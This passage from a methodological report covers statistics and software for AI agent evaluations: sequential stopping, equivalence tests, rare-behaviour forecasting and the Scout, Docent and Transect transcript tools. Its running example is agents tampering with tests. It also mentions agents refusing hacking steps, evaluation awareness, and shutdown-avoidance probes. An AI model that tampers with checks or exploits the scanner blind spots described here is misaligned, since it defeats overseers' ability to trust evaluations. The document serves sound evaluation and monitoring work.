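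The savings depend heavily on how many runs the evaluator had planned. In a separate test on a science benchmark, optstop reached its stopping point at run 247 whether the plan was for 250 runs or 500, saving 1% of the runs in the first case and 51% in the second. In the main test, all three pass-or-fail settings needed more than 200 runs, so a plan with one run per task would have saved nothing. A design with 100 tasks and five repetitions saved between 46% and 80%.

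The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations with ten repetitions per task, 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The intervals seem to leave out the uncertainty from choosing the tasks, because their reported widths match those of an interval for the average over the tested tasks. Pilditch instead attributes the low coverage to small samples. Leaving out that uncertainty would reduce coverage to about 82% at the simulations' intraclass correlation of 0.09, and to about 59% at a correlation of 0.3, as in the tampering example. An evaluator who wants to predict performance on new tasks should therefore recalculate the interval with clustered standard errors before deciding to stop.

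### Rare events and task order

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because the first few hundred runs may contain none. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so a threshold of ±2.5 points effectively becomes ±0.5. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it on synthetic data. In one case, 0.65% of the runs were successes. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But this test applied the safeguard to rates below 10%, not the default 1%. If optstop had compared its estimate of 2.7% with the default threshold, the safeguard would not have been active at run 120.

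The default is also too loose for a tampering rate of 2%. Three cases in 150 independent transcripts give a 95% Wilson interval from 0.7% to 5.7%. The interval is only 5 points wide, but its upper end is eight times its lower end. For rare behaviours, a target set relative to the rate makes more sense, for example ±1 point at a rate of 2%.

Tasks must also run in random order. If a benchmark goes from easy to hard, an early estimate describes only the easy tasks. Inspect, the AISI evaluation framework that optstop plugs into, can shuffle tasks but does not by default. The order can also affect the savings. When Pilditch replayed the rubric results in 15 random orders, optstop saved 96% to 97% of the runs, compared with 57% to 92% in the original order.

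### Whether the savings carry over to long agent runs

The main tests used short public benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and writing, in which the model answers each question once. The statistics work the same way for agents, and AISI argues that skipping even a few long runs can save a lot. But an evaluator who can do only a dozen runs cannot expect to save 57% to 97%. With 12 independent runs and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends almost 30 points on either side, so the evaluation will not reach a target of ±2.5 points. A looser target might be realistic. With 100 tasks and five repetitions, a target of ±10 points saved 92% of the runs.

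Running tasks in parallel can also bias the estimate when successes and failures take different amounts of time. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs at once, and successful runs take two hours while failed ones take ten. After three hours, every finished run is a success. Shuffling the tasks does not help, because the bias comes from the order in which runs finish. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the documentation for this feature of Inspect, the framework passes on each score when its run completes. A stopping rule for agents should therefore wait for a whole batch to finish before using any of its results. Runs already in progress also reduce the saving from stopping early. In the science test, they caused a live evaluation to end at run 259 instead of 247, and twelve extra agent runs could cost thousands of dollars.

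*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money differently, by stopping individual agent runs early and predicting their outcomes from what the agent has done so far and from other agents' past runs. This may work for estimating scores, but an evaluator looking for tampering would miss any that would have happened after the run was stopped.

### Reading transcripts in random order

An evaluator can also use sequential stopping to decide how many transcripts to read. The runs have already finished, so the estimate isn't biased toward runs that finish quickly. The evaluator shuffles the transcripts once, before reading any, then reads them in that order and recalculates the interval after each batch.

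Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the share of variant A's 400 transcripts that contain tampering, to within 5 percentage points. If the true share is 10%, an ordinary 95% interval with the finite-population correction reaches this precision after about 103 readings. With Pocock's threshold for five looks, it takes about 138. The ordinary interval is roughly right if the evaluator stops only because of its width. If the evaluator might also stop because a result looks significant, they need the stricter threshold or a confidence sequence. If they can read only 50 transcripts, the ordinary interval is still about ±8 points, and they should report that width rather than the target.

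For a comparison, the evaluator should track the interval for the difference between the variants. If the shares are 5% and 10%, measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 140 randomly chosen transcripts from each variant's 400. Stopping separately for each variant may mean A and B are measured on different tasks, which loses the benefit of pairing. Shuffling the tasks and reading both variants' transcripts of each task together avoids this.

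Shuffling is enough to describe a fixed set of 400 transcripts, even if runs of the same task resemble each other, but it is not enough to predict behaviour on new tasks. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses random order to draw valid conclusions about a fixed set of benchmark questions from the first 161 in each group. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read price charts, warns that shuffling does not remove the dependence between related observations. For predictions about new tasks, each step of the sequential test should therefore add a whole task, with all the runs the evaluator plans to read from it.

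The evaluator should also finish any transcript they start. If they discard a long transcript because the token budget runs out partway through, long transcripts will be underrepresented. If long transcripts are more likely to contain tampering, the estimate will be too low.

### Stopping because nothing has been found

After dozens of clean transcripts, a reader may want to stop because there seems to be nothing to find. A precision rule can lead to the same decision for a different reason. With no cases, the Wilson interval is less than 10 percentage points wide after only 35 transcripts. If the variant tampers in 5% of its runs and the runs are independent, there is a 17% chance that the first 35 are all clean. The evaluator would then stop with an estimate of zero, having read about a third as many transcripts as a variant with a 10% rate would require.

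Setting a minimum number of readings in advance prevents this. The minimum should depend on the highest rate that the evaluator is willing to miss. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the evaluator needs 59 independent transcripts if the rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. If all of them are clean, the evaluator should report an upper limit on the rate rather than zero.

Stopping at the first case of tampering causes the opposite error. If an evaluator does this and divides one by the number of transcripts read, the estimate averages about 26% when the true rate is 10%. Stopping there is reasonable when looking for an example, but the evaluator needs to keep reading to estimate the rate.

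## Telling a true null result from a sampling artefact

Suppose a reader flags tampering in 3 of 50 transcripts for variant A and 4 of 50 for variant B. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.7), but this doesn't show that the variants tamper equally often. The standard error of the difference is 5.1 percentage points, so the approximate 95% interval for B's rate minus A's runs from −8 to +12 points. The results are compatible with A tampering in 5% of its runs and B in 15%.

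A large p-value means the data would be unsurprising if the variants didn't differ, but the data may be just as unsurprising if they did. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that always inferring "no difference" from a non-significant result would produce many false negatives. With 50 transcripts per variant and true rates of 5% and 10%, this rule would be wrong 84% of the time. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

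A null result can be misleading because there were too few transcripts or because the measurement missed a real difference. Equivalence tests and Bayesian methods address the first problem. The second requires checking what the evaluator ran and read.

### Testing for equivalence

No sample can show that two rates are exactly equal. As Dienes (2014) explains in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, an interval that includes zero also includes values on either side of it, so a null hypothesis can be accepted only if it is a range. The evaluator therefore chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as unimportant, and tests whether the true difference is smaller.

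The usual method is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the evaluator can reject a difference of −M or lower, where M is the margin, and the other whether they can reject a difference of +M or higher. For a measured difference d, the test statistics are

(d + M)/SE and (d − M)/SE.

With 3 of 50 against 4 of 50 and a margin M of 5 points, the two test statistics are 7/5.1 = 1.37 and −3/5.1 = −0.59, with one-sided p-values of 0.08 and 0.28. Both p-values would have to be below 0.05, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −M and +M. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test uses 5%.

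Lakens describes four possible outcomes when the evaluator also runs the ordinary significance test. The table shows each one for a margin of 5 points and independent transcripts.

| Cases found, A and B | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 22 of 400 | −2.1 to +3.1 | −2.6 to +3.6 | Equivalent |
| 20 and 48 of 400 | +3.8 to +10.2 | +3.2 to +10.8 | Different |
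| 100 and 140 of 2,000 | +0.8 to +3.2 | +0.5 to +3.5 | Different, but by less than the margin |
| 3 and 4 of 50 | −6.4 to +10.4 | −8.0 to +12.0 | Undetermined |

The first and last rows would both appear in a paper as "no significant difference", although only the first supports a claim that the variants behave alike.

If both true rates are 5%, the number of independent transcripts per variant that gives an 80% chance of establishing equivalence is

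n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.05² ≈ 326.

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the test can fail if the measured difference is too far in either direction. Reading 652 transcripts (326 per variant) of 200,000 tokens each would take 130 million tokens, more than six times the reading budget in the tampering example. The requirement rises to about 617 per variant if both rates are 10%, and to about 2,030 if both are 5% but the margin is 2 points. It also rises if the true rates differ slightly. If they are 5% and 7%, showing that the gap is under 5 points takes about 770 transcripts per variant.

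Clustering increases the required sample size here too, to about 520 runs per variant with ten runs of each shared task and the same correlations as before. An evaluator who only needs to show that B is no more than 5 points worse than A can drop one of the two tests and needs only about 235 independent transcripts.

The formula fails when there are no cases of tampering. If neither variant tampers in its 50 transcripts, the estimated standard error is zero and the variants pass the equivalence test at any margin. An interval built from the Wilson limits for each rate runs from −5.1 to +5.1 points, which is slightly too wide to show equivalence at a 5-point margin.

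### Choosing and defending the margin

The best defence of a margin is that a smaller difference wouldn't change anyone's decision. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, give the example of lower back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. For a coding agent, the evaluator might base the margin on how many incidents the monitoring team can investigate. If the agent will do 1,000 jobs a week and the team can investigate 50 more incidents a week than it does now, the margin could be 5 percentage points, because an increase of that size would add 50 incidents a week.

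When no such threshold exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the largest feasible sample can test. This makes the resource limit explicit, but it can produce a margin that nobody would otherwise accept. With 50 transcripts per variant and tampering rates of 5%, the margin would be about 13 points, so a variant that tampered in 17% of its runs would fall within it.

Replications sometimes use a third approach called small telescopes. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, set its margin at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. A smaller effect may still exist, but the original study was too small to provide convincing evidence of it. Lakens applies the approach to a claim that exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The replication found a difference of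 0.03 on a seven-point scale, and rejected differences beyond 0.384 in either direction with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. An evaluator could use small telescopes to check an earlier report that one model cheats more than another, but the check would not show that a difference smaller than the margin is harmless.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (Liao, Midya and Berg, 2019) reanalysed 22 trials of beta-blockers after heart attacks. The data favoured a meaningful effect by 36 to 1 with a margin of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but slightly favoured no meaningful effect with a margin of 0.3. The evaluator should therefore fix the margin before seeing the results and state it wherever they claim equivalence.

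Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, add that the margin must not depend on the observed data, so setting it as a multiple of the observed standard deviation makes the test invalid. A margin of half variant A's measured rate has the same flaw. For rare behaviours, a ratio may still be more sensible than a fixed number of percentage points, since a 5-point margin would treat rates of 0.1% and 4% as equivalent. The evaluator can then set a limit on the ratio of the true rates, such as 1.5, and compare it with an interval for that ratio.

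The margin also applies to true rates, not flag rates. A reader with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98% shrinks every gap between true rates to 48% of its size, so two variants whose flag rates differ by less than 5 points could have true rates that differ by more than 10. To test for a 5-point margin in true rates, the evaluator has to use a margin of 2.4 points for flag rates. At true rates of 5%, that takes about 1,250 independent transcripts per variant.

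### Bayesian evidence for a null

An equivalence test controls how often the evaluator wrongly claims equivalence, but only a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the variants are equivalent. To estimate this probability, the evaluator draws pairs of rates from the posterior and counts the share that differ by less than the margin. For 3 of 50 against 4 of 50, uniform priors on both rates give a probability of about 63% that the true difference is under 5 points.

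Liao and colleagues prefer reporting this probability to using a popular rule that accepts the null only if the whole 95% posterior interval lies within the margin. The rule gives the same result, "undecided", when the interval barely crosses the margin and when half of the posterior lies outside it, while the probability differs between these cases.

A Bayes factor instead measures how far the data shift the odds. For a null hypothesis that the difference lies within the margin, it is

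Bayes factor = (posterior odds of lying within the margin)/(prior odds of lying within the margin).

Two independent uniform rates have a 9.75% chance of being within 5 points of each other, so the prior odds are 0.108. The posterior odds are about 1.69, which gives a Bayes factor of about 16. Halsey cites a convention that a factor of 3 is moderate evidence for the null and 10 is strong evidence, so the example provides strong evidence.

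That result should worry anyone who relies on the convention, because the posterior still gives a 37% chance that the difference exceeds the margin. The factor is large mainly because the uniform prior spreads its probability over gaps that nobody expected, such as 10% against 80%. A more realistic prior, Beta(1, 19), has a mean rate of 5% and puts 63% of its probability within the margin. The Bayes factor then falls to about 1.9, which is hardly evidence, since it raises that 63% only to about 76%.

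| Prior for each rate | Prior probability within 5 points | Posterior probability | Bayes factor for the null |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 10% | 63% | 16 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 63% | 76% | 1.9 |

This is the usual objection to Bayes factors, and *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) gives it as a reason to prefer estimation. Liao and colleagues explain why the posterior probability is steadier. A wide prior puts more weight on large differences, which explain the data poorly, and this favours the null. But a wide prior also gives the null a low prior probability. The two effects partly cancel in the posterior, whereas the Bayes factor divides out the prior odds and keeps only the first effect. However, a prior concentrated within the equivalence margin can make the posterior probability of equivalence look high with almost no data.

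Researchers disagree about which method works best in practice. Linde and colleagues recommended Bayes factors because the other methods rarely detected equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson repeated their simulations, with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, after adjusting the Bayesian methods so that all the methods had the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence. The Bayes factor, the posterior-interval rule and the best frequentist test then performed almost identically. The two one-sided tests detected equivalence less often when the samples were small or the margin was narrow. To keep false claims at 5%, the threshold for the Bayes factor had to range from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior, so a fixed threshold of 10 does not give a consistent error rate. The simulations used normally distributed data, but Campbell and Gustafson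 expect similar results with other kinds of data.

For transcripts, the posterior probability seems to be the more useful Bayesian summary. The evaluator should report it under at least two reasonable priors and state the margin.

### When the reader finds nothing

If a reader with sensitivity s reads n independent transcripts of a variant whose true rate is p, each transcript produces a correct flag with probability ps. The chance of no flags at all is (1 − ps)ⁿ. Zero flags therefore rule out a rate p, with 95% confidence, when

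(1 − ps)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to decide how many transcripts to review before declaring a benchmark free of common flaws. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they recommend about 75 transcripts for a human reader with 80% sensitivity and about 120 for a scanner with 50% sensitivity. The formula gives exact values of 74 and 119.

| Rate to rule out | Perfect reader | 80% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity |
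| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

The stricter figures, 199 transcripts at 50% sensitivity and 99 for a perfect reader, are labelled as ruling out 2.5% but correspond to 3%. At 2.5%, the formula gives 239 and 119 transcripts.

*Missing data as data* describes the rule of three, a quick estimate in which zero events in n observations give a 95% interval from 0 to 3/n for the event rate. If the reader has sensitivity s, the upper limit becomes 3/(ns). For example, if a reader with 50% sensitivity flags none of 50 transcripts, we can rule out only rates above about 12%.

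The calculation assumes that the reader raises no false alarms. Mohl and colleagues justify this by having people verify every flag and counting only confirmed cases. Without verification, a reader with 98% specificity would have a 78% chance of flagging at least one of 75 transcripts from a variant that never tampers.

It also assumes that transcripts are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose the true rate is 5%, the intraclass correlation is 0.3 and task rates follow a beta distribution. A reader who never misses a case would then find none in 60 transcripts from six tasks 27% of the time, compared with 5% if the transcripts were independent. Ruling out a 5% rate would take 140 transcripts from 14 tasks.

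Sensitivity is an estimate, so a cautious evaluator uses the lower end of its interval. The tool-failure scanner caught an estimated 74% of cases, with an interval from 42% to 100%. Using 42% instead of 74% raises the number of transcripts required from 80 to 142.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses will almost certainly be absent from a sample of 400 transcripts, yet it may occur every day in a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such behaviours from inputs that haven't yet produced them. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to the query shows the behaviour. A query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%, but a single attempt would probably look safe.

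The method forecasts how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more queries. For each query with elicitation probability p, it calculates a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the upper tail of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows

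log S(ψ) = aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. The value of −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Along the line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by two thirds again, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

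Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The test measured the chance of one exact sentence, so most of the probabilities were tiny and even these misses were small in absolute terms.

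The method did better on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the forecasts differed from the true maximum by an average of 5 percentage points. A more realistic test used at least 100 full responses to each query and checked them for a key word. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

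None of these tests involved long agent runs. For a single short answer, the model's own output probabilities can give the elicitation probability directly, but for an agent the evaluator has to repeat the task. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each at $5 a run would cost $500,000. Jones and colleagues suggest taking a few samples of each query and dropping those that are clearly not among the worst, which would lower the cost. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, and users who adapt their requests to the model would break that assumption. Searching for inputs that trigger the behaviour avoids the need for a large sample, but it can find inputs that would never come up in practice or miss ones that would.

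### Checking an apparent null

An equivalence test can pass because the transcript reader missed a real difference. The checks below therefore start with the data and run the test only once the rates are trustworthy.

| Check, in order | Explanation it can exclude |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Compare coverage and length by variant | The reader saw a smaller share of one variant's text |
| 2. Plant known positives | The reader can't recognise the behaviour, or does so less often in one variant |
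| 3. Reread a random share of unflagged transcripts | The reader misses natural cases that differ from the planted ones |
| 4. Correct both rates for reader error | The reader's mistakes cancelled a real gap |
| 5. Test equivalence | The sample was too small to reveal an important difference |
| 6. Repeat with new samples and new runs | Luck in the readings or the runs hid the difference |
| 7. Vary the defensible analysis choices | The null depends on one arbitrary decision |

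Suppose two variants each attempt the same 40 tasks ten times, and A tampers in 20 of its 400 runs while B tampers in 48. A scanner flags 20 of A's transcripts and 18 of B's. If the evaluator treats the transcripts as independent, the 90% interval for the difference in flag rates (B minus A) runs from −3.0 to +2.0 points. With a chosen margin of 5 points, the raw flags pass the equivalence test, even though the actual tampering rates in these runs differ by 7 points.

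The evaluator first compares lengths and finds that A's transcripts average 100,000 tokens and B's 200,000. The scanner read 100,000 tokens of each, so it covered all of A's text but only half of B's. Scanning the rest brings B's flags to 32, or 8%. The evaluator should also compare how the runs ended, since a token limit that stops one variant more often can end its runs before tampering that would otherwise have occurred, leaving nothing in the transcript to find.

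Next, the evaluator inserts tampering at various depths into 100 human-confirmed clean transcripts of each variant. The scanner flags 80 of A's and 60 of B's, so it misses more of B's tampering even with full coverage. A planted violation has to appear in the transcript itself. Mohl and colleagues produced many runs in which the agent ignored a leaked answer, and counting such runs as positives would understate the scanner's detection rate. Planted acts can also be too obvious, so a high detection rate shows only that the scanner detects acts like the planted ones.

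Rereading tests the scanner on natural cases. People confirm 16 of A's 20 flags and 29 of B's 32, then read 100 random unflagged transcripts of each variant. They find one missed case for A and five for B. A has 380 unflagged transcripts and B has 368, so each missed case represents about 3.8 cases for A and 3.7 for B. The estimated totals are therefore 19.8 cases for A and 47.4 for B, or 5.0% and 11.9% of transcripts. If the rereading had found no missed cases, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts could still have contained tampering.

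The fourth check corrects the flag rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using each variant's sensitivity from the planted cases and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rates are 5.1% for A and 11.9% for B, almost the same as the rates from the rereading. This suggests that the planted cases were about as hard to detect as natural ones. If the rereading had given much higher rates, the planted cases would probably have been too easy to detect, and the evaluator should have trusted the rereading.

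The equivalence test becomes meaningful only at this point. Suppose the estimated difference of 6.9 points has a standard error of 3.2 points, including clustering by task and the uncertainty from rereading. The 90% interval then runs from 1.6 to 12.2 points, well past the margin, and the 95% interval, from 0.6 to 13.2, excludes zero. The apparent null was an artefact of coverage and uneven sensitivity. If the interval had included both zero and the margin, the right conclusion would have been that the study was inconclusive.

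Repeating a study tests for different sources of chance depending on what the evaluator repeats. Drawing another 100 unflagged transcripts shows how much the estimate depended on the first 100. New runs of the same tasks show how much it depended on chance in the agents' behaviour, and new tasks show whether the result extends beyond the original 40. Scanning the same transcripts again shows only whether the scanner is consistent. Even if the true gap is 6.9 points, a second study of the same size would have about a 42% chance of missing significance. The evaluator should therefore combine the two estimates rather than treat a non-significant repeat as a refutation.

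The last check concerns decisions that another competent evaluator might have made differently. Pilditch and colleagues list the scanner's model, its rubric, the unit of analysis and the statistical method, and they warn that choices that each seem reasonable can together produce a finding nobody can reproduce. Their software also helps test whether labels change when categories are renamed but keep their definitions. Thresholds can also matter a lot. In 298 of the development transcripts that Mohl and colleagues graded for access to answers, people found 32 clear violations. Including potential violations raised the total to 63 and lowered the GPT-5.4 scanner's specificity from 0.93 to 0.77.

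For the tampering comparison, the evaluator might use either of two scanner models and either of two severity thresholds, and either include or exclude crashed runs, which makes eight possible analyses. They should choose these before seeing the results and report all eight. If the difference stays between 5 and 9 points, no single choice is responsible for it. If it ranges from −1 to 9, the evaluator has to explain which choices matter and why. All eight analyses use the same runs, so the range isn't a confidence interval. Close agreement also doesn't rule out a shared mistake, such as a rubric that leaves out one way of tampering.

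## Software for analysing long transcripts

Checking an apparent null result requires labels for hundreds of transcripts and a record of what the reader saw in each one. Inspect Scout, Docent and Transect automate much of this work. Scout, which Meridian Labs built with the AI Security Institute, runs scanners over large collections of logs. In Docent, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, a coding agent writes and runs the analysis. Transect extends Scout with a clickable timeline of a long run. The evaluator still has to work out how many runs to collect and whether two variants differ.

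### Inspect Scout

Dubois and colleagues illustrate Scout with a seven-step procedure. The evaluator states the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs in a database, reads some of them, narrows the question, writes a scanner, validates it against human labels and uses the results. In their example, models had done unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, and the evaluator wanted to find out whether the evaluation had worked as intended. In some low-scoring transcripts, agents declined key steps as "too dangerous", so the evaluator narrowed the question to refusals.

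Scout reads logs from AISI's Inspect framework. Meridian Labs also lists the coding agent Claude Code as a source, along with services that record the activity of AI applications, such as LangSmith and MLflow. Other sources need a custom import. The evaluator can then filter the transcripts by any recorded field, such as the benchmark or whether the run finished.

Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs and checked that every combination of model and evaluation had the same number of runs. But their database contained 1,247 transcripts from four models, and 1,247 isn't divisible by four, so the models can't have contributed equal numbers. A small imbalance may do no harm, but a large one could mean that one model's runs crash more often. Recounting the transcripts for each variant after every filter would help catch such imbalances.

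The simplest Scout scanners search for text patterns. One ready-made scanner looks through tool outputs for "command not found" and returns the message and the missing command for each match. An agent that tries the same missing command five times produces five results, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count commands or transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* also describes ready-made scanners for refusals and for signs that a model knows it is being tested.

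For a model-based scanner, the evaluator writes a question and chooses the form of the answer, such as yes or no, a number or a category. Scout prompts the model to explain its answer with references to numbered messages, and retries if the answer has the wrong format. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring citations because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Their own scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so they made its instructions clearer.

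The evaluator also needs to check what the model receives. The Scout function that turns messages into text for custom scanners removes system messages by default. If the rule against editing tests is in the system message, the model receives the edit but not the rule. A scanner that reads only messages also misses anything logged as a separate event, which may include file operations and network requests.

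Scout can split a transcript into chunks when it exceeds the scanner's context window. Evaluators should check how the chunk labels are combined into one transcript label, because flagging a transcript whenever any chunk is flagged multiplies false positives.

To validate a scanner, the evaluator labels some transcripts in Scout's viewer or a spreadsheet, and Scout compares the scanner's answers with those labels. Dubois and colleagues chose to label 25% of their dataset. A fixed percentage is a poor guide to how many transcripts to label, because the sample may contain too few cases of a rare behaviour. A quarter of 1,247 transcripts is 312, which would include only about three cases of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts.

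When a scan fails, Scout by default records the error and continues. The evaluator can then retry the failures or close the scan without them. Suppose 40 of variant B's 400 transcripts fail because they are too long, and the scanner flags 30 of the other 360. Counting the failures as clean gives a flag rate of 7.5%, and leaving them out gives 8.3%. If all 40 contain tampering, the correct figure could be as high as 17.5%, so retrying them is much better than guessing their results.

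Scout saves its results as tables that the evaluator can load into pandas, a Python library for data analysis, or pass to a statistics package. To compare tampering rates, the evaluator needs one row per transcript with the variant, task, run number, label, total tokens, tokens read and chance of selection. The chance of selection comes from the evaluator's sampling plan, so they have to add it themselves.

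### Docent

A Docent user types a question into a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor, and the agent writes a Python script called an analysis plan. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example with four steps. A query in a restricted form of the database language SQL selects 100 transcripts. A language model summarises the mistakes made by the agent in each transcript, another query gathers the summaries, and a final model call sorts them into five to ten clusters. Every row that a query returns becomes one model call, so the query determines the model's input and the number of calls the evaluator pays for.

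The query also determines which transcripts are sampled. The first step in the example is called "Sample 100 transcripts", but it takes the first 100 in order of identifier. If the identifiers are random, this works as well as a random draw, although it selects the same 100 every time. If they follow the order of the tasks, the sample covers only the first few tasks.

In Docent, a transcript is one agent's conversation, so a run with sub-agents can contain several. Suppose a collection has 90 runs with one agent each and 10 runs with ten agents each. The ten larger runs make up 10% of the runs but 53% of the transcripts (100 of 190). An evaluator who wants the share of runs with tampering should therefore sample runs rather than transcripts. Docent queries return at most 10,000 rows, so a single query with one row per run would return less than half of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730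 runs.

For long transcripts, the plan can give the model only some of the messages, such as the last five or the three on either side of an error. The messages keep their original numbers, so citations still point to the right place. By default, the model receives all the messages but no metadata. Leaving out the metadata helps with blind grading if it includes the score and the name of the model being graded, though the messages may still reveal them.

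To measure how common a behaviour is, the evaluator writes a rubric for a language model to apply to every run. Transluce provides tools for turning a vague term such as "cheating" into a detailed decision procedure, and for comparing the model's verdicts with human labels. Docent stores the rubric's version number with each verdict. One of Transluce's example queries uses the verdict from the latest rubric version available for each run, so it mixes two definitions of cheating if the evaluator revises the rubric and rescores only some of the runs. Specifying a single rubric version in the query avoids this.

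Clustering can reveal categories that nobody thought to put in a rubric. However, cluster sizes are not reliable rates, since a model chose the categories after seeing the summaries, and each summary may have left out other mistakes. Transluce also warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, the evaluator should have the model measure each transcript separately and then compare the measurements.

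The agent can also write a report that cites runs for its claims. According to Transluce, each step can cite only the items it received directly. A step that clusters summaries can therefore cite the summaries but not the transcripts behind them. To check a claim, the evaluator may have to trace it through several steps of the plan. In some of its example prompts, Transluce tells the agent to accept its own plan automatically. This saves time, but it means nobody reviews the sampling query before the model calls begin.

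### Transect

Transect analyses one or more runs of a single task. It numbers the agent's outputs in order and places everything else on that scale, including token use, context compactions, messages from human operators and the work of sub-agents. A reviewer can then see, for example, whether the agent changed its approach soon after a compaction. The scale shows order rather than time, so two neighbouring outputs could be a second or an hour apart.

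Some of these markers are taken directly from the log without a language model. For others, language models divide the run into phases and label each phase from a fixed vocabulary. The evaluator writes the vocabulary once for each family of similar evaluations, and Pilditch and colleagues advise fixing it before comparing runs. Transect adds a "none of the above" category because judges forced to choose among unsuitable labels can be consistently wrong.

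The judge assigns phase labels from short digests of the turns. Each digest contains up to 300 characters of the agent's message, up to 300 of its reasoning, any instructions to sub-agents and the names of the tools it used. This may be enough to tell debugging from writing, but not to detect tampering, because a command that deletes a test and one that runs it can both appear as a call to the same tool. An evaluator looking for tampering needs a custom scanner that reads the commands. Transect also labels some turns from their neighbours without judging their content, so a continuous band on the timeline doesn't mean that a model assessed every turn.

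The evaluator can use one judgement per item, repeated judgements by one model, or judgements by several models. If there is more than one judgement, the most common label is used. When only one model judges, a second pass reviews labels with low confidence or agreement, plus a random sample of the others. The verifier in this pass is shown the original answer, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a blind second opinion. Pilditch and colleagues stress that even perfect agreement doesn't show that a label is correct.

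Transect links labels and events on the timeline to their source turns, so a reviewer can check them against the transcript. It also stores the individual judgements and any changes the verifier made.

If the evaluator doesn't specify which runs to analyse, Transect defaults to the first successful run of the task, or the first run if none succeeded. With ten runs per task and a 20% success rate, at least one run succeeds on 89% of tasks. An evaluator who used the default on each task would therefore mostly read successes, even though 80% of the runs failed. Pilditch and colleagues advise setting the selection explicitly for any analysis that needs all runs or a planned sample.

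### What the evaluator still has to supply

The table is based on Scout's documentation from March 2026, Docent's from August 2026 and version 0.2.0 of Transect.

| | Inspect Scout | Docent | Transect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted formats | Inspect, Claude Code, several tracing services, custom imports | Runs converted to Docent's format | Inspect logs, exports from the OpenClaw agent framework |
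| Long context | Chunks, message filters | Slices, staged summaries | Short digests in batches |
| Selecting transcripts | Filters on recorded fields | Database queries, which can include sampling | One task at a time, favouring a successful run by default |
| Validation | Comparison with human labels | Comparison with human labels | Agreement between judgements; human labels need a separate analysis |
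| Provenance | Explanations citing numbered messages | Saved plan, citations to its inputs | Links to source turns, record of each judgement |
| Statistical output | Tables of labels | Tables, counts and averages | Tables, with intervals for judge diagnostics |

Filters and queries can define the strata for a stratified sample, but the evaluator has to choose how many transcripts to draw from each stratum and record every transcript's probability of selection. The evaluator also has to collect human labels for transcripts from each variant, compute weighted, clustered standard errors, correct for multiple comparisons where needed, and set any equivalence margin.

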